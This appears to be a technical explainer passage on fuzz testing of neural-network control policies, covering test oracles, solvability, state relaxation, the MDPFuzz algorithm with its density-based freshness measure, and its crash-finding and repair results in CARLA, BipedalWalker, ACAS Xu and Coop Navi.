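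DeepHunter's rule that a slightly rotated image of a cat still shows a cat is a metamorphic relation. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a 2018 tool that applies the same idea to driving by generating rainy or snowy versions of a road image and looking for inconsistent behavior across them.

Pang and colleagues argue that inconsistency is too strict an oracle for a policy. They took a driving policy that had won the camera-only track of a competition in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. Two seconds into a run, they forced its steering from 0.02 (almost straight ahead) to 0.5 (a right turn). An image-based test would count that as an error, but the policy brought the car back to normal driving over the next few frames.

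They then ran the policy 1,000 times from random starting states. Each run lasted ten seconds and contained 100 decisions. In randomly chosen frames, they replaced the policy's steering with full left or full right.

| Share of decisions replaced | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

At the 10% level, a tester who counted every altered decision as an error would report 10,000 errors in 1,000 runs, but only 23 of those runs would end in a collision.

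The experiment probably understates the danger of a policy's own mistakes. Errors in random frames and directions are brief and partly cancel out. A network that gets one frame wrong will often get the next wrong too, because the two look alike, and will then steer the wrong way for several frames in a row. Steering full left for five seconds also replaces 50% of the decisions, and it would surely cause more collisions than the scattered errors did. So the figures are good evidence against using inconsistency as an oracle, but they do not show that a policy can safely get half its decisions wrong.

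Pang and colleagues' own oracle is based on outcomes in the simulated world. A run fails if the car hits a vehicle or a building, if two aircraft collide, or if the walking robot falls. Testers can substitute another outcome as long as it lowers the reward, which the fuzzer uses for guidance. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) also counts a CARLA run as a crash if the car does not reach its destination within 200 steps. Under this added rule, a car that never moves would fail every test, although it would pass nearly all of them if only collisions counted.

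### Mutating only the initial state

A conventional fuzzer can change any byte of an input file, but someone testing a policy can freely set only the initial state of an episode, because the later states depend on what the policy does. If the tester moved a lorry three metres sideways between two frames, the policy would see a jump that could not happen on a real road, and a crash afterwards might not be evidence of how the policy drives. Pang and colleagues therefore mutate only the initial state, such as the positions of the vehicles or the ground ahead of the robot, and let the simulator produce the later states.

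Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss bugs. A policy that drives smoothly from every ordinary start may never skid, so the tests never show whether it can recover from a skid. The tests also can't include a gust of wind or a pedestrian who steps out at the sixth second, unless the simulator's initial state already determines that event. They left out changes to roads and buildings because these would require handmade templates, which would make the method harder to apply to new environments.

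Other researchers reach the middle of an episode by controlling the environment. Their tools choose what the environment does at each step and search for a sequence of choices that makes the policy fail. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues argue in *Debugging a Policy* (2022) that such a failure may be unavoidable. If the tool can send a lorry straight at the car the policy is driving, a collision is not evidence that the policy drives badly.

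A gentler method is to let the simulator produce the unusual states. The π-fuzz tool, from *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022), takes a stored state, applies random actions to it, and keeps the resulting state if it is far enough from the stored ones. The random actions are the mutations, and distance between states replaces code coverage. A test can start mid-episode without a break in continuity because the simulator has produced every step. But the simulator must be able to restore any saved state, and random actions may lead to states that the policy would never enter by itself.

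### Crashes that no policy could avoid

Unlike a parser crash, a crash under a learned policy is not always caused by a fault in the policy. If an episode starts with a car travelling at full speed towards a wall one metre away, every policy will hit the wall.

Pang and colleagues define a bug as a crash from a solvable initial state, meaning one from which some policy could reach the end of the episode without a crash. Formally, the policy π has a bug at *s*₀ if its state sequence from *s*₀ contains a crash after the start, while the sequence of an optimal policy π\* from *s*₀ contains none.

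Solvability is hard to establish because it concerns all possible policies. A tester can prove that a state is solvable by finding one sequence of actions that works, but proving that it is unsolvable requires ruling out every sequence. Even if each of BipedalWalker's four motors had only three speeds, there would be 81 possible actions per step and about 10⁵⁷² sequences of 300 steps. A quick way to find the best action in every state would avoid this search, but a tester who had one would have had little need to train a policy.

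Steinmetz and colleagues show how badly a plain count of failures can mislead. They tested learned policies on standard puzzles from AI planning, the study of how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a start to a goal under exactly known rules. They used random walks to generate the test states. In a puzzle called Spanner, the pool for each instance held about 143 states on average, and the policy solved only about three of them, but an exact check showed that none of the failures was avoidable. In two other puzzles with dead ends, an average of 1.1% and 4.6% of failures were avoidable. In six puzzles where the agent can always undo an action, every failure was avoidable and therefore a bug. These proportions won't carry over to driving, but they show that the share of failures that are bugs can range from none to all, depending on the environment.

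### Mutation limits and simulator checks

One answer is to generate only initial states that are solvable by construction. For BipedalWalker, Pang and colleagues mutate the sequence of ground types but keep the first 20 stretches flat and put flat ground between any two obstacles. In CARLA, they change the positions and angles of 100 vehicles. The car under test starts at rest, and the simulator rejects abnormal placements. Pang and colleagues argue that the car can always avoid a crash by stopping, because the other vehicles will not cause one.

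They also tested a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They mutated the planes' positions and speeds, kept every speed below 1,100 feet per second, and stated that an avoiding action always exists. The speed limit alone can't guarantee this, because it also depends on where the planes start. Two aircraft flying head-on at that speed from 2,000 feet apart would meet in less than a second.

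These limits take little computing time, but each environment needs a new argument, which may depend on the oracle. If only collisions count as failures, every CARLA start is solvable because the car can stop. This argument fails if the car must also reach a destination. Kang and colleagues describe each CARLA start with 66 numbers, subject to many unstated constraints, and consider it impractical to determine whether each start is feasible. Strict limits also remove hard starts that a good policy could survive, and a well-trained policy is probably most likely to fail on those.

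### State relaxation

Eniser and colleagues avoid the question of solvability by comparing the policy's outcomes from two states. A state *t* relaxes a state *s* if any policy that succeeds from *s* has a counterpart that succeeds from *t*, which makes *t* at least as easy as *s*. If the policy under test succeeds from *s* but fails from *t*, it has a bug at *t*.

For example, a car might drive on a two-lane road divided into cells. It starts at cell 0 in the left lane and moves forward one cell per step. It can change lanes as it moves but can't brake, and it crashes if it enters an occupied cell.

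| Start | Occupied cells | Solvable? | Result of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | left 3, right 5 | yes | gets through |
| *t* | left 3 | yes | crashes |
| *u* | left 3, right 3 | no | crashes |

The tester knows the obstacles and the results, but not the "Solvable?" column. Start *t* is start *s* with one obstacle removed. The policy got through *s* by moving right before cell 3 and left again before cell 5, and the same moves would take it safely through *t*, so the crash at *t* is a bug. The tester can create harder versions of start *u* by adding obstacles, but the road stays blocked at cell 3 and the policy crashes in all of them. The oracle therefore correctly never reports *u*.

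The same reasoning works when outcomes are random. Let *P*(π, *s*) be the probability that π fails from *s*, and let *P*\*(*s*) be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve there. If *t* relaxes *s* and π fails more often from *t* than from *s*, then

*P*\*(*t*) ≤ *P*\*(*s*) ≤ *P*(π, *s*) < *P*(π, *t*)

so some policy does better than π at *t*.

When a policy fails from a test state, π-fuzz looks for a harder state that the policy can solve. If the policy succeeds, π-fuzz looks for an easier state from which it fails. Eniser and colleagues allowed up to 500 tries per test state, with only one small change per try. Large changes seldom help, because a policy that copes with heavy traffic will nearly always cope with an empty road. In three games with obstacles, including a two-lane highway driving game, the method found thousands of distinct bugs in well-trained policies.

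This test is one-sided, and it is least effective on the worst policies. A policy that never changes lanes crashes at *t*, and it also crashes in every version of *t* with added obstacles, since the obstacle at cell 3 is still there. The oracle therefore reports nothing, even though *t* is easy to solve. The test also requires extra episodes and someone to define what "easier" means, which is simple for obstacles, deadlines and fuel, but harder for the weather or the behavior of other drivers. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) shows how to derive such relations automatically, but only for planning problems with exactly known rules.

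### Bug confirmation in AI planning

Steinmetz and colleagues define a bug more broadly, as any state where the policy does worse than the best possible policy, measured either by the cost of reaching the goal or by whether the policy reaches it at all. Deciding whether a given state is a bug, which they call "bug confirmation", is at least as hard as finding an optimal plan.

They judge the whole run because a fault can't always be traced to a single decision. Suppose an agent can reach the goal directly from either of two neighbouring states, and moving between the two costs nothing. Moving to the neighbour and then to the goal is as good as going straight there, so neither move is a mistake by itself. But a policy that always moves to the neighbour goes back and forth forever.

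Steinmetz and colleagues examined whether planning researchers' many methods for bounding the best possible cost could confirm bugs without a full search, and found that they mostly could not. If the policy's plan costs 10, a proof that no plan costs less than 6 doesn't confirm a bug, because the best plan might still cost 10. A known plan that costs 8 does confirm one, so the tester has to find a better plan than the policy's. Steinmetz and colleagues also proved that comparing such bounds across two states adds nothing. State relaxation can confirm bugs because it also uses the fact that one state is easier than the other, so the policy's success in the harder state proves that a solution exists in the easier one.

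One practical oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from a state from which the policy failed, then hands control back to the policy. If the policy now reaches the goal, the state was a bug. In the six puzzles where every failure was a bug, the oracle confirmed between 19.8% (VisitAll) and 97.8% (Transport) of the failures. It misses bugs that take more than two better moves to correct.

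Even this shallow search was slow. The policies usually took at least 0.2 seconds per decision, runs often lasted hundreds of steps, and Steinmetz and colleagues allowed ten hours to check a pool of at most 200 states. They consider hours of testing reasonable for a policy that people want to certify. In a driving simulator, the tester would also have to reduce continuous steering to a few options and restore the full traffic scene before trying each one.

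### A second policy

Kang and colleagues get their evidence that a solution exists from a second policy, trained independently for the same task, which they run from every start where the policy under test crashes. They count the crash as a failure only if the second policy succeeds. This is differential testing, as in DeepXplore, but it compares the outcomes of whole episodes instead of single outputs.

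The second policy in each environment was the available one with the lowest failure rate on random starts. It failed on 0% of them in Mountain Car, 0% in BipedalWalker and 2.5% in CARLA, while the policies under test failed on 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2%, respectively. The check needs no planner or definition of an easier state, and it requires a second episode only after a crash. But it also requires a strong second policy, which may be as hard to obtain as a good first one.

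If the simulation is deterministic, every crash that passes the check is a real bug, because the second policy has found a way through. However, the check also discards real bugs. If the second policy also hits the lone obstacle from start *t* on the two-lane road, the check treats *t* as infeasible, like the blocked road at *u*, even though relaxation has already proved that *t* is solvable. But a second policy that gets through *t* would expose the driver who never changes lanes, which relaxation cannot do.

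How much this matters depends on how much the two policies' failures overlap. In CARLA, if the second policy fails only where the first one does, the check discards 2.5 of every 7.2 crashes on random starts, or about 35%. If the failures are unrelated, it discards only 2.5% of the crashes. Two policies that learned the same task in the same simulator probably share some weaknesses, so the true figure is likely to be between these. It may be higher during fuzzing, because fuzzing favors difficult starts, where the second policy may also fail. The discarded crashes include the hardest solvable situations, where even the best policy available fails. So the number of crashes that pass the check is a lower bound on the number of bugs found.

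### Random environments and replay

A developer who wants to fix a crash has to be able to reproduce it. That is difficult if the environment is random or if the policy chooses its actions partly at random, as some do, because the same initial state can then lead to different episodes. If an initial state leads to a crash in one run out of ten, there is a 35% chance that none of ten replays will crash.

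Eniser and colleagues deal with this by fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its random events. (It is unrelated to the seeds in a fuzzer's corpus.) With the same random seed, start and actions, the episode repeats exactly. They call a failed run a "seed-bug" if some other policy would have succeeded under the same random seed. This takes far fewer episodes than estimating probabilities, because telling a failure rate of 10% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence takes well over a hundred runs from each state.

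The drawback is that identifying a seed-bug relies on hindsight. Suppose overtaking a lorry is the safest choice, but the lorry swerves in one episode out of a hundred. Under the random seed that produces the swerve, a policy that stayed behind would have been safe, so overtaking counts as a seed-bug even though it was the better decision. Eniser and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and report that most of the states with seed-bugs in their games were genuine bugs.

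Fixing the random seed can also interfere with relaxation. If a simulator draws random numbers for one vehicle after another, removing a vehicle may change the numbers that the others receive. The remaining cars may then behave differently, so the new episode isn't necessarily easier, even with less traffic. A second policy's success in a random simulator is also ambiguous, because it may have been luck.

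### Rare failures and an early alternative to fuzzing

Well-trained policies seldom fail, so testing them from random starts is slow. Pang and colleagues sampled random CARLA starts for two hours and found one crash. A failure that happens on one start in 10,000 takes 10,000 episodes to find on average, or about 28 hours at ten seconds each. Kang and colleagues estimated failure rates from 1,000 random starts, but a policy that passes all 1,000 could still fail on about 0.3% of starts, at the usual 95% confidence level.

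In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed a way to find rare failures, before anyone had built a general fuzzer for policies. As Pang and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that weak and strong policies fail in similar situations. A policy is weak early in training and fails often, so the tester collects failures from that period and uses them to train a classifier that predicts whether an initial state will lead to failure. The tester then concentrates on the states the classifier marks as risky. If the riskiest 1% of initial states contained half of all failures, testing only those states would find failures 50 times as fast as random sampling.

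This assumption may fail, because training can remove the early mistakes and leave others that were absent from the classifier's data. The classifier will then direct the tester away from those. Pang and colleagues, who built the rival tool MDPFuzz, raise this objection and argue that relying on old training data makes it harder to find new kinds of crash. The method also requires records from training, which MDPFuzz does not need and an outside tester is unlikely to have.

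## MDPFuzz, 2022: the whole loop applied to a policy

MDPFuzz needs only a simulator that can start an episode from a chosen state and return the states and total reward that follow. Pang and colleagues built it by finding a counterpart for each part of a conventional fuzzer:

| Part of the loop | AFL | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | input file | initial state |
| Test run | one run of the program | one episode |
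| Sign of something new | an edge that no earlier run took | freshness: a state sequence with low estimated density |
| Energy | depends on speed, coverage and age | sensitivity of the total reward to a small change in the start |
| Failure | software crash or hang | collision or fall |

Unlike AFL, MDPFuzz also keeps a mutant that earns a lower total reward than its parent, even if the state sequence is familiar.

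### The algorithm line by line

In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
 1  corpus = N random initial states
 2  set up two density models with random parameters
 3  for each seed s in corpus:
 4      energy[s] = sensitivity(s)
 5      reward[s], states = run(s)
 6      density[s] = check_density(states)
 7  until 12 hours have passed:
 8      pick seed s with probability energy[s] / total energy
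 9      m = mutate(s), within the limits for valid starts
10      r, states = run(m)
11      d = check_density(states)
12      if states contains a crash:
13          save m as a failure
14      else if r < reward[s] or d < threshold:
15          add m to corpus
16          energy[m], reward[m], density[m] = sensitivity(m), r, d
```

Lines 1 to 6 prepare the corpus. Pang and colleagues allowed two hours for this step, before the 12 hours of fuzzing.

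Line 8 picks a seed at random, favoring those with high energy, and line 9 changes it slightly. For the driving tests, it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the vehicles' positions. For BipedalWalker, it adds a random whole number from 0 to 4 to the codes for the types of ground. The limits on mutations should keep every start solvable.

Line 10 runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 300 depending on the task. Line 11 computes the density of the resulting state sequence. If the density is below the threshold, the same function updates the density models so that similar sequences will look less new in future. This update happens before the crash check, so runs that crash can also make similar sequences look less new.

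Lines 12 and 13 save a start that leads to a crash but leave it out of the corpus. MDPFuzz therefore never mutates a start that already fails, since doing so could easily produce hundreds of near-copies of one crash. The crashing start's parent stays in the corpus, however, and can still produce several similar crashes.

Line 14 checks a mutant that didn't crash against the two reasons for keeping it. Line 16 then estimates the new seed's energy, which requires at least one more episode and adds noticeable time in a slow driving simulator.

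### Sensitivity as energy

To estimate a seed's energy, MDPFuzz runs the policy from the stored start and from a slightly shifted copy, then compares the total rewards:

*E* = |*r* − *r*′| / ‖Δ*S*‖

Here *r* is the total reward from the original start, *r*′ is the reward from the shifted one, and ‖Δ*S*‖ is the length of the shift, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared components. The chance of choosing seed *k* is *E*ₖ divided by the sum of all the energies. With three made-up seeds, the calculation looks like this:

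| Seed | *r* | *r*′ | ‖Δ*S*‖ | *E* | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 290 | 0.5 | 20 | 20% |
| B | 250 | 210 | 4.0 | 10 | 10% |
| C | 120 | 155 | 0.5 | 70 | 70% |

Seed B has the largest change in reward but gets the lowest energy, because the shift that produced the change was eight times as long. Seed C gets the highest energy even though its reward rose. Using the absolute value makes sense because a start where a tiny shift greatly improves the outcome is probably close to one where another tiny shift makes it much worse. In BipedalWalker, a fall subtracts 100 points from the reward, so a start on the boundary between walking and falling will usually have high sensitivity.

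The estimate is rough because it rests on one random shift. If the dangerous direction is to the left and the shift goes right, the reward may not change. The seed's energy is then zero, and MDPFuzz will never select it. MDPFuzz also never revises a seed's energy. AFLFast lowers a seed's energy as more inputs follow the same path, but seed C would keep its weight of 70 even after a thousand fruitless mutations. Its chance of selection would fall only as new seeds joined the corpus.

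### The density of a state sequence

MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier state sequences fill the region around a new one, and treats a low density as high freshness. A list of earlier sequences wouldn't be enough to judge freshness, because the simulator's states consist of real numbers and two runs almost never match exactly.

For a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the rules of probability give

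*p*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₙ) = *p*(*s*₀) · *p*(*s*₁ | *s*₀) · *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₀, *s*₁) · … · *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

The last factor depends on the entire history. Under the Markov property, only the latest state matters, so each factor shortens to *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ). By the definition of conditional probability, this equals *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / *p*(*s*ₜ), which gives the formula that MDPFuzz uses:

*p*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₙ) = *p*(*s*₀) × ∏ *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / *p*(*s*ₜ), for *t* from 0 to *n* − 1

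MDPFuzz therefore has to estimate only the density of single states and the density of pairs of consecutive states, however long the episode is.

Suppose that a car's state is its lane, L or R. In earlier episodes, 60% of consecutive pairs were LL, 10% were LR, 10% were RL and 20% were RR, so the car was in the left lane 70% of the time. A run that stays in the left lane for four steps has probability 0.7 × (0.6/0.7)³, or about 0.44. A run that goes L, R, L, R has probability 0.7 × (0.1/0.7) × (0.1/0.3) × (0.1/0.7), or about 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, only the second run is fresh.

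The pairs resemble AFL's edges. Unlike AFL, MDPFuzz can count a sequence as new if it combines several uncommon pairs, even when each pair has appeared before.

The product depends heavily on the sequence's length. In the same example, a run that stays in the left lane for 100 steps has a probability of about 2 in 10 million, so even the most ordinary long run falls below 0.01. Real states are continuous, so they have densities, which can be greater than 1, unlike probabilities. If the 99 ratios in a 100-state sequence have a geometric mean of 0.9, their product is about 0.00003; if the mean is 1.1, the product is about 12,500. Mazouni and Gotlieb rebuilt the tool in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) and observed that most densities were close to either zero or infinity.

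The density also depends on the units. Recording one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres divides the density of a 100-state sequence by 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, even though the car drove the same way. A tester could correct for this by scaling the data or averaging the log density over the steps, but the published formula does neither. A threshold of 0.01 therefore means different things in different tasks, and in episodes of different lengths within the same task.

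The derivation also assumes that the recorded state has the Markov property. In their driving example, Pang and colleagues describe each state with 17 numbers, which can't include the positions of all 100 vehicles, so the formula is only an approximation there. It can still work as a novelty score, because the score only has to rank sequences sensibly.

### Gaussian mixtures and DynEM

MDPFuzz estimates the two densities with Gaussian mixture models. A Gaussian is the familiar bell curve, extended to several dimensions. A mixture adds up *K* of them:

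*p*(*x*) = φ₁ *N*(*x* | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K *N*(*x* | μ_K, Σ_K)

Each Gaussian in a mixture has a centre μ, a covariance matrix Σ that sets its width and tilt, and a weight φ. The weights add up to 1. With enough Gaussians, a mixture can approximate any smooth density. For driving, one Gaussian might cover waiting at a junction and another steady driving on a straight road. MDPFuzz uses two mixtures, one for single states and one for pairs of states joined end to end.

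The Markov formula makes these models much smaller. A driving episode of 100 states with 17 numbers each contains 1,700 numbers. A single Gaussian over all of them would have 1,445,850 variances and covariances to estimate. A Gaussian over single states has 153, and one over pairs of consecutive states has 595. According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, the original experiments used 10 Gaussians in each mixture.

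The standard way to fit a mixture is expectation-maximization (EM). It estimates how likely each bell is to have produced each data point, then moves and reshapes the bells to fit their share of the data, and repeats both steps until little changes. A fuzzer would have to rerun standard EM on all its stored data whenever it found a new sequence. Pang and colleagues avoid this with DynEM, which adapts an online form of EM that Cappé and Moulines published in 2009. DynEM keeps running summaries of the data, called sufficient statistics, and recalculates the bells from them. It updates the summaries with each new sequence without going back to the old ones.

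The idea is easiest to see with one bell and one number per state. Suppose the states are speeds, with an average of 10 metres per second and an average square of 104. The variance is 104 − 10² = 4. A car then reaches 20 metres per second, and the update gives this observation a weight of 0.01:

- new average: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 10.1
- new average square: 0.99 × 104 + 0.01 × 400 = 106.96
- new variance: 106.96 − 10.1² = 4.95

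The bell curve has barely moved, but it is wider, and the density at 20 metres per second is about 12 times as high as before. With several curves, the observation counts toward each one in proportion to how likely it is to have come from that curve.

Pang and colleagues illustrate the effect on a whole sequence. A mutant's state sequence has a density of 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the mutant joins the corpus and DynEM updates the models. The same sequence now has a density of 0.048. Later sequences like it will score about the same, so they will no longer count as fresh, just as AFL counts an edge as new only once.

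AFL's record keeps every edge for the whole run, whereas older observations in MDPFuzz gradually lose influence. With a fixed update weight of 0.01, which Mazouni and Gotlieb confirmed with the tool's developers, an observation's influence falls to about 37% of its original size after 100 further updates. Old behavior can therefore become fresh again. That may help if it returns the fuzzer to a neglected region, but it also means that freshness measures novelty relative to recent discoveries more than to the whole test campaign.

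### Lower reward as a reason to keep a mutant

Freshness directs the search towards unfamiliar behavior, which may be safe, so MDPFuzz also uses reward to direct it towards failures. Driving policies usually lose reward for collisions, running red lights and speeding, and gain it for progress along the route. If a mutant lowers the total reward from 300 to 280 and a mutant of that one lowers it to 240, MDPFuzz keeps both. A series of these small steps may lead to a crash that a single mutation couldn't reach.

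Unlike edge coverage, reward can change gradually, for example as a robot starts to stumble. However, low reward doesn't always mean danger. A car that waits behind a lorry for the whole episode is safe but earns little reward for progress, so MDPFuzz would keep its initial state as a promising seed.

MDPFuzz compares a mutant's reward only with its parent's. A mutant with a reward of 250 stays if its parent scored 260, but if its parent scored 240, it stays only if it is fresh. If small mutations lower the reward as often as they raise it, this rule alone keeps about half of them. AFL discards nearly all of its mutants, so MDPFuzz's corpus is far less selective, and choosing energy well matters more.

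### The cost of measuring freshness

The obvious alternative to a density model is to compare each new state sequence with every stored one and measure the distance to the nearest, as TensorFuzz does with neuron activations. The time this takes grows with the corpus. Pang and colleagues measured both methods on sequences from the driving simulator, with 100 states of 17 numbers each:

| Stored sequences | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
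|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to every stored sequence (seconds) | 5.31 | 26.10 | 54.19 | 156.87 |
| Density check (seconds) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the 12-hour driving test described below, MDPFuzz spent about 12.4 seconds per mutation. Adding 54 seconds to each would have cut the number of mutations from about 3,500 to about 650.

The table correctly shows that distance comparison takes longer as the corpus grows while the density models' time stays flat, but 54 seconds is surprisingly long. Comparing a sequence of 1,700 numbers directly with 1,000 others takes 1.7 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in milliseconds. The figure probably reflects a slow implementation or a more elaborate distance measure. With efficient code, distance comparison might have been fast enough for a corpus of a few thousand seeds, so the table is weak evidence that the density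 models were necessary.

Pang and colleagues also considered principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data into a few directions of greatest variation. An existing software fuzzer uses an online version of PCA to measure distances between seeds with little computation. Pang and colleagues rejected PCA because it captures only linear structure and needs inputs of a fixed size, whereas MDPFuzz can lengthen its episodes during a campaign to stress a robust policy more. But longer episodes would also change the scale of the density, so the tester would need a new threshold.

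### The five policies

The tests covered five policies in four environments. Two of the policies drive a car in CARLA, using camera images to set its steering and acceleration. One was trained with reinforcement learning and is the driver used in the altered-steering experiments in the last section. The other was trained with imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert, and was first on the CARLA leaderboard at the time.

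The original ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a large table. The version that Pang and colleagues tested replaces the table with 45 neural networks to save memory. Each network takes five numbers as input and chooses either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks were trained by supervised learning on correct actions that a developer supplied.

Coop Navi (Cooperative Navigation) is a small OpenAI game in which three agents have to reach a set of landmarks without bumping into each other. Each agent chooses its direction and speed based on the positions of the agents and the landmarks. The agents learn together through multi-agent reinforcement learning. A crash is a collision between two agents, so either or both may be at fault.

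The fifth policy controls BipedalWalker. It is a publicly available network trained with a reinforcement-learning method called TQC.

The size of an initial state differs greatly between these environments. Mazouni and Gotlieb count 4 numbers for ACAS Xu, 12 for Coop Navi, 15 for BipedalWalker and 406 for CARLA. A fuzzer can explore a four-dimensional space fairly thoroughly in a night, but it can sample only a tiny part of a 406-dimensional one.

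### Crashes found in 12 hours

Pang and colleagues fuzzed each policy three times on one machine, for 12 hours each time. The counts are averages over the three runs, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Policy | Steps per episode | Mutations | Crashes | Crashes per 10,000 mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,476.7 | 161.7 | 465 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,166.7 | 88.0 | 278 |
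| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,602.0 | 124.0 | 188 |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,542.7 | 135.7 | 8.4 |
| Coop Navi | 100 | 531,200.3 | 80.7 | 1.5 |

The crash counts varied little across the three runs, with a standard deviation between 4.9 and 12.7. In one of the CARLA crashes, the car starts from rest with nothing touching it, accelerates without steering, and hits a fence after five seconds. It could have avoided the fence by steering left or reversing.

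Crash rates differ by a factor of about 300 across the five policies, although the crash totals look similar. Coop Navi's 81 crashes came from more than half a million episodes, while the CARLA driver trained by reinforcement learning crashed in nearly one mutation out of 20. Each environment has its own mutations and definition of a crash, so the table doesn't rank the policies by safety.

A crash count can overstate the number of distinct faults, because two starts that differ only in a small shift of one vehicle can produce the same collision and count twice. AFL can partly address this by comparing the edges that two crashing inputs cover, but Pang and colleagues don't group their crashes in a comparable way. A developer with 162 crashes therefore can't tell from the count whether there are 162 faults to fix or only a few.

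Pang and colleagues also measured how much of each 12-hour run went to MDPFuzz's own computation rather than to the policy and its environment. The fuzzer used 0.55 hours (5%) with the CARLA reinforcement-learning driver and 3.79 hours (32%) with BipedalWalker. ACAS Xu and Coop Navi can run much faster than real time, and in that mode the fuzzer used 9.15 hours (about 76%) and 9.87 hours (about 82%), respectively.

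Pang and colleagues call this overhead reasonable, and for CARLA it clearly is. But in the two fast environments, a simpler fuzzer could have run several times as many episodes in the same 12 hours. Measuring freshness is worthwhile there only if it improves the choice of tests enough to make up for running fewer of them.

Pang and colleagues report no comparison with random testing, so we can't tell how many of these crashes it would also have found. The closest substitute is the two hours of seed sampling in CARLA, which produced one crash. That is 0.5 crashes an hour, against 13.5 during fuzzing, which suggests a 27-fold advantage. But one crash is too few to estimate a rate reliably. At the 95% confidence level, the true average could be as high as 5.6 crashes in two hours, which would reduce the advantage to about fivefold. Seed sampling also runs extra episodes to estimate sensitivity,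 so a plain random tester would have tried more starts in the same time. Pang and colleagues say that sampling produced almost no crashes in the other environments but give no figures.

### Fuzzing with and without freshness

Pang and colleagues tested the value of freshness by running a variant without coverage, which keeps a mutant only if the reward falls. Both versions began with the same corpus and ran for up to 12 hours. Based on the run with the median number of crashes, they report that the full version found many more crashes than the variant, and they consider this strong evidence for freshness. In 2024, however, Mazouni and Gotlieb could not reproduce the benefit in most of their tests.

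The ACAS Xu run suggests how freshness might help. The two versions found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. After that, the coverage-free variant found hardly any more and soon stopped because it had run out of seeds, while the full version found another 37 crashes in the remaining eight hours. This would fit with reward having led the search into a few low-scoring regions and freshness having helped it leave them.

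However, the published algorithm never removes a seed from the corpus, so a fuzzer that followed it could not run out of seeds. The program must have had a rule for discarding seeds that the published description omits, and that rule may have contributed as much to the early stop as the missing freshness measure did.

Pang and colleagues also compared the state sequences that the two versions reached in the CARLA test of the reinforcement-learning driver. They plotted each version's estimated density in two dimensions, and the full version covered a wider area. This confirms that the mechanism works as intended, but the evidence is partly circular because the full version is designed to keep starts that widen this density. Wider coverage helps a tester only if it leads to more or different crashes.

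### Neuron activations and a crash detector

Pang and colleagues plotted the neuron activations of crash runs and normal runs with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar points together. Crash and normal activations formed separate clusters in all five policies, while activations from randomly mutated starts mostly mixed with the normal ones.

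Pang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that MDPFuzz reaches abnormal logic inside the network that random mutation rarely triggers. A simpler explanation is that a car about to hit a fence has a fence filling its camera image, and an unusual image will activate unusual neurons even in a sound network. Comparing guided runs that crashed with random runs that mostly didn't also fails to isolate the effect of guidance. To separate these effects, a tester would need crash runs found by random mutation, or successful runs from equally unusual situations.

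The difference may still be a useful warning signal, whatever its cause. For each policy, Pang and colleagues collected 6,000 activation patterns, half of them from crash runs, and set aside 20% for testing. They grouped the rest with mean-shift clustering, which finds dense regions of data points. Their detector raises an alarm when a new pattern is too far from the normal clusters.

MDPFuzz evaluates the detector by AUC, the area under the curve of true alarms against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal pattern gets a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC was 0.78 for the CARLA driver trained by reinforcement learning, 0.79 for the one trained by imitation, 0.95 for ACAS Xu, and 0.97 for both Coop Navi and BipedalWalker.

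Half of the test patterns were abnormal, a far higher share than on a road. Suppose a detector catches 90% of abnormal patterns and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones. If only one pattern in 1,000 is abnormal, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be genuine. The AUC also doesn't measure how early the alarm comes, and an alarm a tenth of a second before a collision would hardly help a driver. Unlike the fuzzer, the detector also needs access to the neurons.

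### Repairing ACAS Xu

Pang and colleagues then used the crashes to retrain the ACAS Xu networks. They labelled all 13,600 frames of the crash sequences by hand with actions that would avoid the collisions, and added 13,600 frames from randomly sampled sequences. The random sequences help keep the networks from getting worse at ordinary cases while they learn the new ones.

In another 12 hours of fuzzing with the same settings, MDPFuzz found 29 crashes in the retrained networks, down 79% from 139 before the repair. On 3,000 random starts that had not led to crashes, the average reward was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after, so the networks had not become worse at routine encounters.

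A fresh search is a much better check than replaying the original 139 crashes, which the networks could have passed by memorising the answers. But it uses the same fuzzer that supplied the training data, so it gives little information about failures that MDPFuzz tends to miss. Pang and colleagues also report no control with networks retrained on the random frames alone, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

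MDPFuzz repaired only ACAS Xu, whose networks are relatively simple. A person can choose the right turn for an aircraft from a short list, but labelling steering angles for thousands of camera images would be much harder. Training the CARLA reinforcement-learning driver from scratch took 57 days.

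## The 2024 replication: does coverage guidance find more faults?

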